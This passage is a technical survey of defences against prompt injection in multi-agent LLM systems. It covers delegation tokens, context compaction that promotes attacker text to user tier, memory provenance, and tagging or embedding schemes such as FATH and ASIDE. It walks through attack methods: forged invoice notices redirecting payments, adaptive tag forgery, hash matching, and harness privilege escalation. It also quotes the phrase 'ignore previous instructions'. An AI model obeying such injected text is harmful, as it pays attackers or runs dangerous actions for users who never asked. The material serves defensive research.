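### Tokens that their holders can narrow

Another way to pass on limited authority is a capability token, a signed, expiring permission to perform a stated action on a stated resource. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If Alice lends a friend her secret code for a nightclub, she cannot cancel the friend's access without changing her own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. With delegation, Alice can revoke the friend's permission separately and trace its use to the friend.

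Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and each restriction *c* produces a new tag from the previous one:

t(0) = MAC(k, identifier)

t(i) = MAC(t(i − 1), c(i))

The holder passes on the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest tag. Suppose the planner receives a macaroon for claim 7316, adds "hotel account only" and sends it to the payments agent. The payments agent cannot remove the new restriction, because that would require the previous tag, which nobody can feasibly compute from the latest one. The payment service knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole sequence of tags. The planner can still use the broader token it kept.

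Because macaroons rely on a shared secret, a bank that could verify them could also create them. Biscuit, a newer format, uses signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a fresh public key. The matching private key signs the next block, which includes another fresh public key, and so on. Anyone with the issuer's public key, such as the bank, can check the entire chain.

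OAuth token exchange is more centralised. The planner presents its token to an authorization server and asks for a new one for the payments agent. The server can narrow the permissions and record that the payments agent is acting for the planner, which is acting for the employee. This lets the company apply its rules in one place, but the server has to be available whenever one agent delegates to another.

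| Method | Who narrows the permission | What a verifier needs | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated prompt | The system that creates the child prompt | The agents' public keys and the parent's policy | The instruction, its parent, the original request and a policy |
| Macaroon | Any holder | The issuer's secret key | The restrictions |
| Biscuit | Any holder | The issuer's public key | The restrictions |
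| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | A way to check that server's tokens | The user, the current agent and possibly earlier ones |

Only the authenticated prompt contains the text of the employee's instruction. The other methods give the payments agent's tool gate only the authorization for a payment of up to 500 euros.

Narrowing a permission also helps against the confused deputy problem. If the planner has permission to pay any registered supplier, the text of an invoice can influence which supplier it pays. Bucci and colleagues advise such an agent to narrow its permission to the one resource it means to use before making the request. This works if the planner takes the hotel's name from the employee's request, but not if it takes the name from the invoice, because the attacker has then already chosen the resource.

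Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents from passing on permissions makes systems less secure. A planner that cannot delegate can share its own credentials with the payments agent, which usually cover more than one payment, or relay every request itself. Either way, only the planner appears in the log. They also warn that users who tire of approving each new permission eventually grant far more than the agent needs.

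### What current protocols sign

Several protocols already carry signed or protected data between agents. None of the four below has a built-in field for an instruction's tier.

| Protocol | What it protects | What the receiver can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | A description of an agent, called an agent card | Who published the description |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Access to a server that provides tools | Which server a token is for and what access it gives |
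| HTTP message signatures (RFC 9421) | Chosen parts of a web request or response | That a key holder signed those parts |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A user's approval of a purchase, called a mandate | What the user agreed to buy, or on what conditions |

An A2A agent card gives an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. Publishers have been able to sign cards since version 0.3, released in July 2025. A bank could use a signed card to confirm that it had found the company's real planning agent, but the signature does not cover the messages the planner sends later. Each A2A message has a role that shows its direction, either "user" for the agent making the request or "agent" for the one responding. The planner's message would have the same role whether its content came from finance, the employee or the small print of an invoice.

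MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that the revision of 28 July 2026 requires each token to name the server it is for, so that a thief cannot use it on a different one. The rules do not require agents to narrow a token's permissions when they delegate. Many operators also don't apply the existing protections. The paper cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers that the survey tested had at least one flaw.

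RFC 9421 comes closest to a general envelope for instructions. A signature can include the time of creation, an expiry, a nonce and the name of the key, which match several fields of the record that finance would sign. The sender chooses which parts of the request the signature covers. An application could put the tier in a header and sign it, along with a hash of the body. If the sender leaves out the hash, an attacker can replace "480 euros" in the body and the signature will still verify. The receiver therefore has to reject any request whose signature doesn't cover the parts it needs.

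AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, most directly addresses the problem of instructions the user never signed. In its original design, a user who is present signs a mandate for an exact purchase, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and leaves the agent to find something that meets them. The employee could sign "this hotel, at most 500 euros, by Friday" before the planner opened the invoice. The payments agent could then check the order against her mandate, however the planner had worded it. Mandates suit purchases better than open-ended requests, because a user may not know the limits of an open-ended request in advance.

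### Requirements that the standards leave unmet

Dantuluri and Sundi set a stricter test for delegation. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs. They derive eight requirements from these threats and compare them with nine existing standards.

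| Requirement | Standards that can meet it fully, in their judgement |
|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Let each delegation only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tie a credential to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE |
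| Spread news of revocation promptly | None |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | None |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

OpenID Connect is a login standard, and DPoP makes a client prove that it holds the key tied to its token. No single standard meets all eight requirements, and two of the requirements are not fully met by any standard. Work on combining the standards is also unfinished. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to issue, at each delegation, a token that is narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent, short-lived and enforced outside the model.

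The ratings are their own reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. The paper's two tables are inconsistent about whether MCP partly covers key replacement, revocation and logging. The credit given to macaroons for tracing authority also needs qualifying, because a macaroon proves that its authority started with the issuer, but an ordinary restriction does not identify the agent that added it. If the hotel payment went wrong, the company could not tell from the token alone whether the planner had passed it on.

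Dantuluri and Sundi also examined agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three restricted what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, so developers have to add those controls themselves.

To show that existing methods could fill the gap, they built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks it before every tool call. It stopped all four threats in their tests and resisted 11 attacks on its own design. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. A check took about 2.6 microseconds.

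These results show that the program enforces its rules, but they do not test working agents, because the agents were simulated without a live model. The 8,100 figure results from giving the comparison agent access to everything, and the 1.5 figure from giving the other agent a small task. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as would any broker using a sound MAC. Its success against the confused deputy must mean that it blocked actions outside the agent's permissions, since it cannot recognise an unwanted payment that those permissions allow. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity was able to use that agent's stolen token. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

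None of the eight requirements covers the rank of an instruction. If the payments agent receives valid tokens from finance and from the employee, it can tell what each permits, but not whose instruction prevails if the two instructions conflict. A child prompt's tier could be capped, like a spending limit, at the lower of its parent's tier and the highest tier its signing key may claim. An order from the planner would then stay at user tier even if the planner described it as a rule from finance.

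It is harder to assign a tier to the amount, because the employee's request is at user tier but the figure of 480 euros came from the invoice, which is data. If the planner's order took the lowest tier of everything the planner had read, the whole order would become data and the payments agent could not act on it. If the order stayed at user tier, the amount would be treated as the employee's instruction even though the hotel wrote it.

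## Memory, summaries and rebuilt context

The hotel wrote the figure of 480 euros, but the payments agent received it in an order that the planning agent had worded. Agents also reword text for their own later use. A claim that lasts three weeks can produce more text than a model can read at once, so the harness keeps notes, summarises old messages and rebuilds the model's input from what remains. Each step creates new text that earlier signatures don't cover, because a signature covers only the exact bytes that someone signed.

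Suppose finance signs a developer prompt that allows payment without a receipt if a manager has approved the claim. If a memory store splits the prompt into pieces to make it searchable, the signature matches none of them. Finance could sign each piece, but then the piece allowing payment without a receipt would verify even if the piece requiring the manager's approval were missing. If an agent translates the prompt into Spanish, the signature still proves what finance wrote in English, but not that the translation kept the condition. Merging text can put content from several tiers into one sentence, as in the planning agent's order to pay 480 euros.

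The agent can sign the new text with its own key. That proves which agent wrote it, but not whether it matches its sources.

### How a summary changes the speaker

Suppose the employee types "please pay my hotel invoice to the hotel's usual account". This time the invoice has no false notice, only a line in the payment details with a different account number, ending in 3321. She moves on to other claims, and the conversation nears the model's limit. The harness then compacts it, which means that a model summarises the earlier messages and the agent continues from the summary. The summary might contain this line:

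"User wants the hotel invoice for claim 7316 paid. 480 euros, account ending 3321. Not yet paid."

The summariser has kept the details the agent needs to finish the job. But if the harness inserts the summary as a user message, the account number carries the employee's tag. When she later types "go ahead and pay it", a program that checks her messages for what she authorized will find account 3321 there.

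Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, insert summaries this way. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the two products, and the summary became a user message every time. They found the same behaviour in the code of eight other harnesses.

### What a summary authorizes

The study tested how this affects Progent, a tool gate that bases an agent's permissions on the user's request. Before any tool runs, a language model reads the latest user message and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and limiting their arguments. Ordinary software then checks each call against the policy. The researchers had Progent write a new policy for every request because the agent completed a second task in 41 of 60 sessions when the policy was renewed, but in only 7 when it was fixed at the first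 request.

The first test was whether the summary's position mattered. In banking tasks that contained an injected instruction, 16 of 30 policies named the attacker's account when the summary was in a user message, compared with none of 28 when the same summary arrived as a tool result.

The main test resembled the hotel example, with a landlord in place of the hotel. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After a compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Two recent models wrote the summaries, using the prompts from Claude Code and Codex. Two other setups of Progent, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5.5, wrote policies from those summaries.

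| What the attacker put in the notice | Summaries that kept the account and marked it as suspicious | GPT-4o policies that allowed payment to it | GPT-5.5 policies that allowed payment to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of account | 16 of 160 | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 |
| An account number in a plain field | 14 of 159 | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 |
| An instruction to the model | 159 of 159 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

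When the notice contained only data, the policies allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 59 per cent with GPT-5.5. Policies written from the user's messages never allowed it with either model. With GPT-5.5, those policies also authorized the payment to the correct account every time, so they did not avoid the attack by refusing all payments.

The summarisers flagged instructions aimed at a model, but they did not flag an account number in a notice, because genuine notices contain account numbers too. Even when a prompt told the summariser to leave such details out, the policy still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41 per cent of banking episodes, usually because it did not restrict the recipient.

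Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully fix this. Let *p(genuine)* be the probability that a system allows payment to the account in a document when the real landlord wrote it, and *p(forged)* the same probability when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with no evidence of who wrote which part:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV(genuine, forged)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. The proof works because the system's decision depends only on the text, so its behaviour can differ between the two cases only as much as the texts do. If the attacker copies the form of a genuine notice exactly, the system must accept the forgery as often as it accepts genuine notices.

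### Carrying the user's words unchanged

The remedy is to give the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, which helps it continue the work, while the authorizer reads only what the user typed. The design works in three steps:

1. When a user message arrives, the receiving program numbers it and computes a MAC over the session, the number, the origin and the exact text.
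2. At each compaction, a trusted program copies all these messages unchanged and in order. It then computes a second MAC over the whole list, the number of messages and a counter for the compaction.
3. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks every MAC, the order of the messages, their number and the counter. It passes on the complete list or nothing. If it passes on nothing, the agent may not call any tool.

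For message *i* in a session, and for the list of *m* messages at compaction *b*, the tags are:

w(i) = MAC(k₁, session, i, origin, text)

s(b) = MAC(k₂, session, b, m, all m messages with their tags)

Each check blocks a different attack. Without the tags on individual messages, an attacker could add a forged one. Without the tag on the list, they could repeat an old message or swap the order of two messages. Without the count, they could leave out the most recent message, which might cancel an earlier instruction to make a payment.

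The researchers replayed 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo. With the summary in a user message and no gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With the gate and the summary supplied as a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. It completed 26 when it read only the user's messages and no summary. One attack succeeded then, but it had also succeeded without any compaction. In the rent test, a newer model paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions under the policy from the summary. Under the gate's policy, it tried to pay 34 times and failed every time.

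The cryptography matters only if the agent can edit the place where the harness keeps the user's messages. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's permission reviewer to attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user, without using MACs. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it gave Progent the same text as their gate in all 40 sessions. When they replayed old messages through a file that the agent could write to, the filter failed, but the gate rejected the messages. Claude Code keeps its session records in such files. The researchers accept that the MACs would be unnecessary if the harness stored these records where the agent could not edit them.

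They have not yet built the gate into a working product, and it protects only what the user has said. If the employee writes "pay whatever the invoice says", the account number comes from a document, and the bound on text-only systems applies again unless someone authenticates the document's source.

### When the harness promotes text itself

Compaction is one of several ways in which a harness raises the rank of text. In the expenses example, the planning agent could read a line in an invoice and hand the task to a helper, called a subagent. The harness starts a new conversation for the subagent and presents the task as a user message, although no user wrote it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. With the tiers ordered tool < user < system, it occurs whenever:

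tier assigned on rebuilding > tier on first arrival

Here the model reads the label correctly, but the label is wrong. The attacker does not have to break into the harness, which works as its developers designed it. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied is different, because there the model misjudges correctly labelled text.

The researchers tested attacks with 13 objectives, such as stealing credentials and deleting a database, on six coding harnesses and achieved all 13 on every harness. Three of the harnesses can also have a second model review risky actions before they run, and the attacks still succeeded at all 13 there. Three older kinds of injection, in which the text stayed at tool tier, achieved none of the objectives on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi and at most 7 on any other harness.

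These totals count an objective as achieved if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. For promotion to user tier, the success rate per attempt ranged from 32 to 100 per cent. Most failures happened before the text was promoted. Once the harness presented the text as a user message, the attack succeeded at least 86 per cent of the time.

One comparison isolates the effect of the label fairly well. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, read an instruction in a project file to start a server, detected a backdoor in the server and refused. When the harness passed the request to a subagent as a user message, the same model started the server. The reviewing model rated the action high risk but approved it because it treated the message as the user's explicit consent.

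The harnesses also promoted text through stored goals and scheduled tasks, which they later sent back to the model as user messages. A project file can even reach system tier if an agent installs it as a new subagent's configuration. The blog article *Context Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes another study, in which Li and colleagues found 282 vulnerable sources of context in 12 coding harnesses, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to the six harnesses.

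A signed record would have shown that the subagent's task had been promoted to user tier. If the harness had required a statement from the login service with every user message, the task would have arrived without one. The harness could then have given the task a lower rank, but it would still have needed a rule to choose the rank.

### A hash chain over the agent's history

Text that stays in storage between sessions raises two separate questions: whether anyone has altered it, and where its content came from. Authenticated context, which *Protecting Context and Prompts* proposes alongside authenticated prompts, deals with alteration. It ties an agent's stored history to one principal, so that one user's agent cannot write into another's, and links every step in a hash chain. When the agent calls a tool, it signs the call with a signature *s*. The tool returns a result, and the system computes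 a new hash from the old one:

H(n + 1) = SHA-256(H(n) || s(n) || result(n))

Each signed call also includes a sequence number, which prevents replays.

If an intruder adds "finance has lifted the limit" to last week's history, the next check will reveal the change, as long as the system keeps a copy of the latest hash that the intruder cannot edit. The hashes use no secret key, so someone who could change the history and all the stored hashes could recompute the chain. The tool's signature on each result provides a further check.

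Suppose the same sentence is in the hotel invoice. The planning agent makes a properly signed call to fetch the invoice, the tool signs the result, and the sentence enters the chain normally. From then on, the chain proves that the history contains exactly what arrived, and even removing the false sentence would trigger an alarm. This helps an investigator find which document misled the agent, but it does not stop the agent from being misled. Compaction has the same effect, because a summary passes verification as genuine model output whether or not it is accurate.

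The design also lets a step require a signed attestation that an earlier step took place, such as a manager's approval of the claim. This feature survives summarising better because the attestation is a separate object, and a summary that mentions an approval cannot take its place. The company has to decide in advance which steps require an attestation.

### Recording what a memory came from

MemLineage, the memory system designed by Ouyang and Hou, addresses the origin of content. It adds a family tree to signed memory entries. In the expenses example, it would work like this:

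1. The planning agent saves the invoice. The entry records who wrote it and gets a trust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. The invoice gets 3.
2. A week later, the agent retrieves the invoice and saves a note: "Hotel now uses account 3321." The agent signs the note, so a signature check alone would accept it.
3. MemLineage lists the entries that the model was reading when it wrote the note. These are the note's parents. It gives each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note.
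4. The note takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*.
5. When the agent later retrieves the note and tries to pay account 3321, the tool gate finds the note's level and refuses.

For a note *c* with parents *p*, the fourth step is:

trust(c) = max of trust(p) over all p with w(p, c) > τ

Higher numbers mean less trust, so the maximum comes from the least trusted parent. If every link in a chain of notes exceeds the threshold, the external label passes from each note to the next, however often the agent rewrites the text. The proof is by induction on the length of the chain.

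The simplest way to set the weights is to assign 1 to everything the model was reading. This misses nothing that the system recorded, but it also labels notes that had little to do with the invoice. Alternatively, a second language model can score how much each parent contributed, or the system can read the weights from the model's attention values if it has access to them.

The tests compared MemLineage with a system that only signs entries:

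| Attack on the memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds an entry without a registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned entry arrives through a legitimate route and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises an outside document and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

These tests were scripted with one fixed outcome each, so they show how the rules work rather than how often attacks succeed against real models. The tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex sent a forbidden email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. In six banking tasks, where the agent had been set up to trust records in tool output, the attack succeeded every time with no defence or with signatures only, and never with MemLineage.

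The main weakness of MemLineage is that, by default, it treats a note without a sufficiently strong parent as trusted. Suppose the scoring model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each further link 70 per cent of the one before. The weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth rewriting breaks the link to the invoice and the note becomes trusted. An attacker who manipulates the scoring model into giving low weights can achieve the same result sooner. The software also assigns a low weight if the scoring model times out. Under the default rule this would remove the warning, although Ouyang and Hou describe it as the safe choice.

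They offer stricter settings, such as a threshold of zero or a refusal to take sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parents. The refusal stops the attack in which an agent saves a note without naming its source. It also blocks a harmless reminder that the user saved directly, since that has no parents either.

### Which tier a derived text should get

A company that stores summaries needs a fixed rule for assigning them a tier. In the table, the summary combines the employee's request with the account number from the invoice.

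| Rule | Tier of the summary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier of its sources | Data | The agent cannot act on the employee's request if it has only the summary |
| The summariser signs it again | User, if the summariser's key covers that tier | The account number gains the employee's authority |
| A person approves it again | User, once the employee confirms | She has to read the summary carefully at every compaction |

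The lowest-tier rule is the safest, but it blocks the most legitimate actions. Once an agent has read one invoice, everything it writes in that session counts as data rather than instructions, and so does everything it later writes from those notes. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 scripted cases in which the agent's context held both trusted and untrusted text and the action was legitimate. A gate that judged the context as a whole refused all 13.

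Signing again adds almost no overhead and keeps every action available, but the rent test shows the danger of giving a summary the user's tier. The summariser's signature is still a useful record of which program produced the text and from which inputs, so a company could restrict the summariser's key to data tier, but that would bring back the loss of usefulness.

Human approval can restore the right tier if the person notices the wrong account, but approval also has to happen often. The Codex sessions in the compaction study averaged about 20 automatic compactions each, although the researchers had set the limit at only 15,000 tokens. Confirming just the payee and the amount before a payment would tire the employee less than approving whole summaries.

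Much of the loss comes from giving one tier to a whole text. If the harness carries the employee's messages unchanged, they can stay at user tier while the rest of the summary becomes data. That still leaves values she never typed, which Ouyang and Hou address by checking each argument of a tool call separately. Their gate allows an argument if a trusted source supports it, and can replace an attacker's account number with the one from a trusted bill. In the same 13 cases, it blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still completed 9 of the actions.

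The tests assumed that someone had already decided which bills to trust. In the expenses example, the company's supplier register could provide the hotel's account number, but the amount may appear only in the invoice. Unless a booking system also holds the price, the gate has to refuse the payment or ask someone to confirm the 480 euros.

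## Getting the model to respect a verified tier

Suppose the gateway has accepted finance's 500-euro limit at developer tier, and the harness has labelled every word of the hotel invoice as data. The model still has to act on those labels. It receives a tier either as a few extra tokens or as a change in the numbers that represent the text. Its response depends on its training, and the signature has no influence on it.

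An attacker can get a forged record past the gateway, or get the model to obey low-tier text that has the correct label. The probability of a successful attack is therefore at most the sum of two terms:

P(success) ≤ P(gateway accepts a forgery) + P(model obeys low-tier text | labels are correct)

The first term is negligible if the signature scheme is sound and the keys are safe. The second can only be estimated by experiment, and has ranged from zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model, how tiers were marked and how hard the attacker tried.

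### Written labels and rules

The simplest way to convey a tier is to write it next to the text and tell the model to respect it. Peh tested this with Prompt Fencing by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Every second review contained a false ending and then a command, such as a "system note" to output a rating of 100. The command succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without fences (141 of 150 on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini) and in none with them.

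The fenced prompts contained labels and signatures, but they also began with six rules that the unfenced prompts lacked. The rules required the model to carry out instructions only from trusted fences and to identify every fence and its rating before answering. One rule, to ignore any "system notes" in untrusted content, describes the attack almost exactly.

The signatures probably contributed nothing to this result. None of these attacks forged or altered a fence, so the gateway had nothing to reject, and the models could not check a signature themselves. At most, an 88-character signature made the tags look more official, if the gateway left it in the prompt. Separating the effects would require two more test conditions, one with the rules alone and one with the rules and unsigned labels. If unsigned labels also stopped every attack, the fall from 260 to 0 would not be evidence for signatures,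 though they would still be useful against forged fences.

The 300 attempts also used only 50 different injected reviews, which each model read three times because every run used the same 100 reviews. If the 300 attempts were independent, no successes would put the true success rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For 50 attempts, the limit is about 6 per cent. Peh, who calls the result a proof of concept, counted only successful attacks, so it is unclear whether the rules changed the ratings of honest reviews.

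An attacker who knows the rules can also write injections to get around them. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters on GPT-3.5, using an attack that tried to make the model return a web address of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time without a defence. The rate fell to 27 per cent when the prompt warned the model about injected instructions, but rose to 84 per cent when the attack told the model to ignore the warning. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these rates do not apply to current models, but they show how misleading a test with fixed attacks, such as Peh's, can be.

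### Secret words

An attacker cannot copy a marker without knowing it. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses this idea to protect one command, file deletion. An encoder replaces any request to delete in the user's message with "toeowx", a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The model is set up to translate "toeowx" into the real deletion command and the ordinary word "delete" into an invalid one. An email that asks the assistant to delete everything therefore produces only an error.

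Suo built one version by prompting GPT-4 and another by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. The test requests came in several languages and wordings, including hints such as "I don't want to see this file anymore". Neither version produced the real command in response to an unsigned request. The prompted model handled every signed request correctly. The fine-tuned model handled all the reworded and implied signed requests, but only 87 per cent of the direct ones and 73 per cent of those in other languages.

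Despite its name, Signed-Prompt contains no cryptographic signature. "Toeowx" is a password that stays the same whatever the rest of the sentence says, so it does not protect the file name. Anyone who sees the password in a log or a summary can put it in the next email. Suo acknowledges that the method depends on keeping the password secret, and suggests giving each user different words.

The test covered only attackers who used ordinary words. None asked the model to reveal the secret word, or to apply "the word your instructions give for approved deletions". The prompted version has the secret word in its input, and Suo notes that phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" can affect models set up this way.

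The encoder is another weak point. It has to recognise every way of asking for a deletion, so Suo used GPT-4 for this too. If the employee pasted a paragraph from an invoice into her request, the encoder could replace the attacker's "delete" along with her own, which would authorize the attacker's instruction.

### Tags that change with every request

FATH replaces the permanent password with fresh tags. Its other innovation is that it does not ask the model to ignore injected instructions. The model may answer them, but it has to put those answers in a part of the output that the application throws away. A request goes through four steps:

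1. The application generates five tags with HMAC, a common type of MAC, from data that changes with each request. The tags in the published example have eight hexadecimal digits.
2. It puts one tag around the user's instruction and another around the outside text.
3. A written policy tells the model to put its reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else inside the three remaining tags. Worked examples show it how to do this with and without an injection.
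4. An ordinary program extracts the answer to the user and discards everything else.

In the expenses example, the model could answer the false notice in full, and the harness would still ignore that answer if it carried the right tag.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 requests with each of three injected tasks: returning a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a text. The table gives their success rates in that order. The combined attack used several standard tricks, and the adaptive attack targeted the defence being tested. The sandwich defence repeats the user's instruction after the outside text.

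| Model | Defence | Combined attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 61%, 70%, 84% | Same attack |
| GPT-3.5 | Sandwich | 1%, 8%, 16% | 47%, 66%, 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | FATH | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 60%, 98%, 72% | Same attack |
| Llama 3 8B | Sandwich | 38%, 48%, 24% | 35%, 39%, 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | FATH | 0%, 1%, 4% | 26%, 34%, 31% |

In the adaptive attack against FATH, the attacker did not know the real tags, but made up new ones and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorized section. On Llama 3, this worked about 30 per cent of the time, so FATH was only slightly better than repeating the user's instruction. Keeping the tag secret from the attacker does not help when the model has it and will apply it on request.

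FATH did better in two other tests. In 510 simulated tool-use cases, neither the combined nor the adaptive attack succeeded on either model. Wang and colleagues also tested an attack in which a program used Llama 3's parameters to search for an effective string of characters. This attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time without a defence and never with FATH, although its goal was only to make the model produce one word.

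They also removed parts of the defence to find out which ones mattered, using GPT-3.5 and the adaptive attack. Without the secret tags, the attack's success rates for the three tasks were 6, 7 and 18 per cent. Without the written policy, they were 34, 38 and 56 per cent. The policy therefore reduced the attack's success more than the tags did, though both contributed. The same comparison lists rates without any defence, but these are identical to the Llama 3 figures in the main results and look like a copying error.

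Random digits would work as well as FATH's HMAC, because the HMAC is computed from changing application data rather than from the instruction or the answer, and the final program only checks for a matching string. FATH also lowered answer quality. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average rating out of 10 fell from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5's own answers and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3's. Developers have to design each application's prompt by hand.

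Both models in these tests are several generations old. Forged role tags deceived newer models in tests by Edelman and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. Those tests did not involve secret tags, but a model that accepts an imitation tag may also overlook a few wrong digits in a secret one.

### Hashes in the tags

The tags in *A2AS* also contain digits, but these are a hash of the message itself. The paper compares this to signing web requests with HMAC but never mentions a secret key. Whether there is a key matters a lot when an attacker controls a document.

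In the published example, the opening and closing tags around an input both contain its eight-digit hash. To end the invoice early, the hotel would have to include a closing tag with the right hash, which depends on the whole text of the invoice. If the hash used no secret key, the hotel could choose the digits first and vary the last few words until the hash matched. That would take about four billion attempts on average, which a graphics card can make in minutes. The hotel would also have to predict the origin and metadata that go into the hash. With a secret key, the hotel could not test its guesses in advance and would have to send an invoice for each one.

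Even a keyed hash would only help the software outside the model, because a model cannot reliably compute a hash. The security instructions in the example also do not mention the digits. They tell the model to treat the outside content in user and tool tags as untrusted. A closing tag with any eight digits might therefore deceive the model, unless the harness removes or escapes such tags first.

In one of the paper's examples, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank account. The hashes only create a record for later investigation. The proposed protection is to give the agent read-only access, mark the invoice as untrusted and have a person confirm account numbers. The paper does not measure how well any of this works.

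### Signals outside the text

Labels and secret tags are text, so an attacker can imitate or refer to them. Developers can instead convey the tier through a separate channel, by using it to change the vectors, each a list of several thousand numbers, that represent tokens inside the model. The model looks up each token's initial vector in an embedding table, then updates it through a series of layers.

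The harness would then send the model two lists of equal length, one with the tokens and one with their tiers. Every token of the false notice would have the tier "data", including the words "System notice" and any role tags the hotel had typed. No text in the invoice could change the list of tiers.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) describes a simple version of this method, known as ISE. It uses a second table with one vector for each of four tiers and adds the appropriate vector to each token. If *x(i)* is token *i*, *k(i)* its tier, *E* the token table and *S* the tier table, the model starts with:

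v(i) = E[x(i)] + S[k(i)]

The model learns the tier vectors during fine-tuning, along with how to respond to them.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The word "pay" then has one vector in the employee's request and a perpendicular one in the invoice. Because the rotation is fixed, the model only has to learn what the difference means. Giving data tokens their own table would double the embedding table and require a large amount of text with instructions and data already marked.

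Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a baseline that used special delimiter tokens and a written explanation. One test placed the same unrelated instruction either in the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the share of instructions obeyed in the first position that the model ignored in the second:

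separation = (obeyed as an instruction and ignored as data) / (obeyed as an instruction)

ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the baseline, usually with little change in answer quality. The next table gives average success rates for injections hidden in outside text. The ISE averages come from the paper's results for each model.

| Test | Delimiters | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
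| BIPIA, injections in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, injections in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, data similar to the training set | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE reduced the risk, but about a third of the attacks in the last row still worked. The averages also combine very different results from different models. On StruQ data similar to the training set, ASIDE cut the attack success rate from 33 to 10 per cent for Mistral 7B but hardly changed it for Llama 2 7B. When users directly tried to make a model break its system instructions, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks, by 3 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

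Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation caused the improvement. They injected instructions into the data given to a trained ASIDE model, then repeated the test with unrotated vectors for the injected words only. The model followed the injected instructions nearly twice as often in the second test, although the text and the model's parameters were the same. This is good evidence that the model was using the rotation as a signal.

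### Repeating the signal at every layer

A signal at the input can fade as later layers update the vectors. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. With either ISE or ASIDE, the classifier at the input made no errors. In later layers, ISE's advantage over ordinary delimiters mostly disappeared, while ASIDE kept the highest accuracy.

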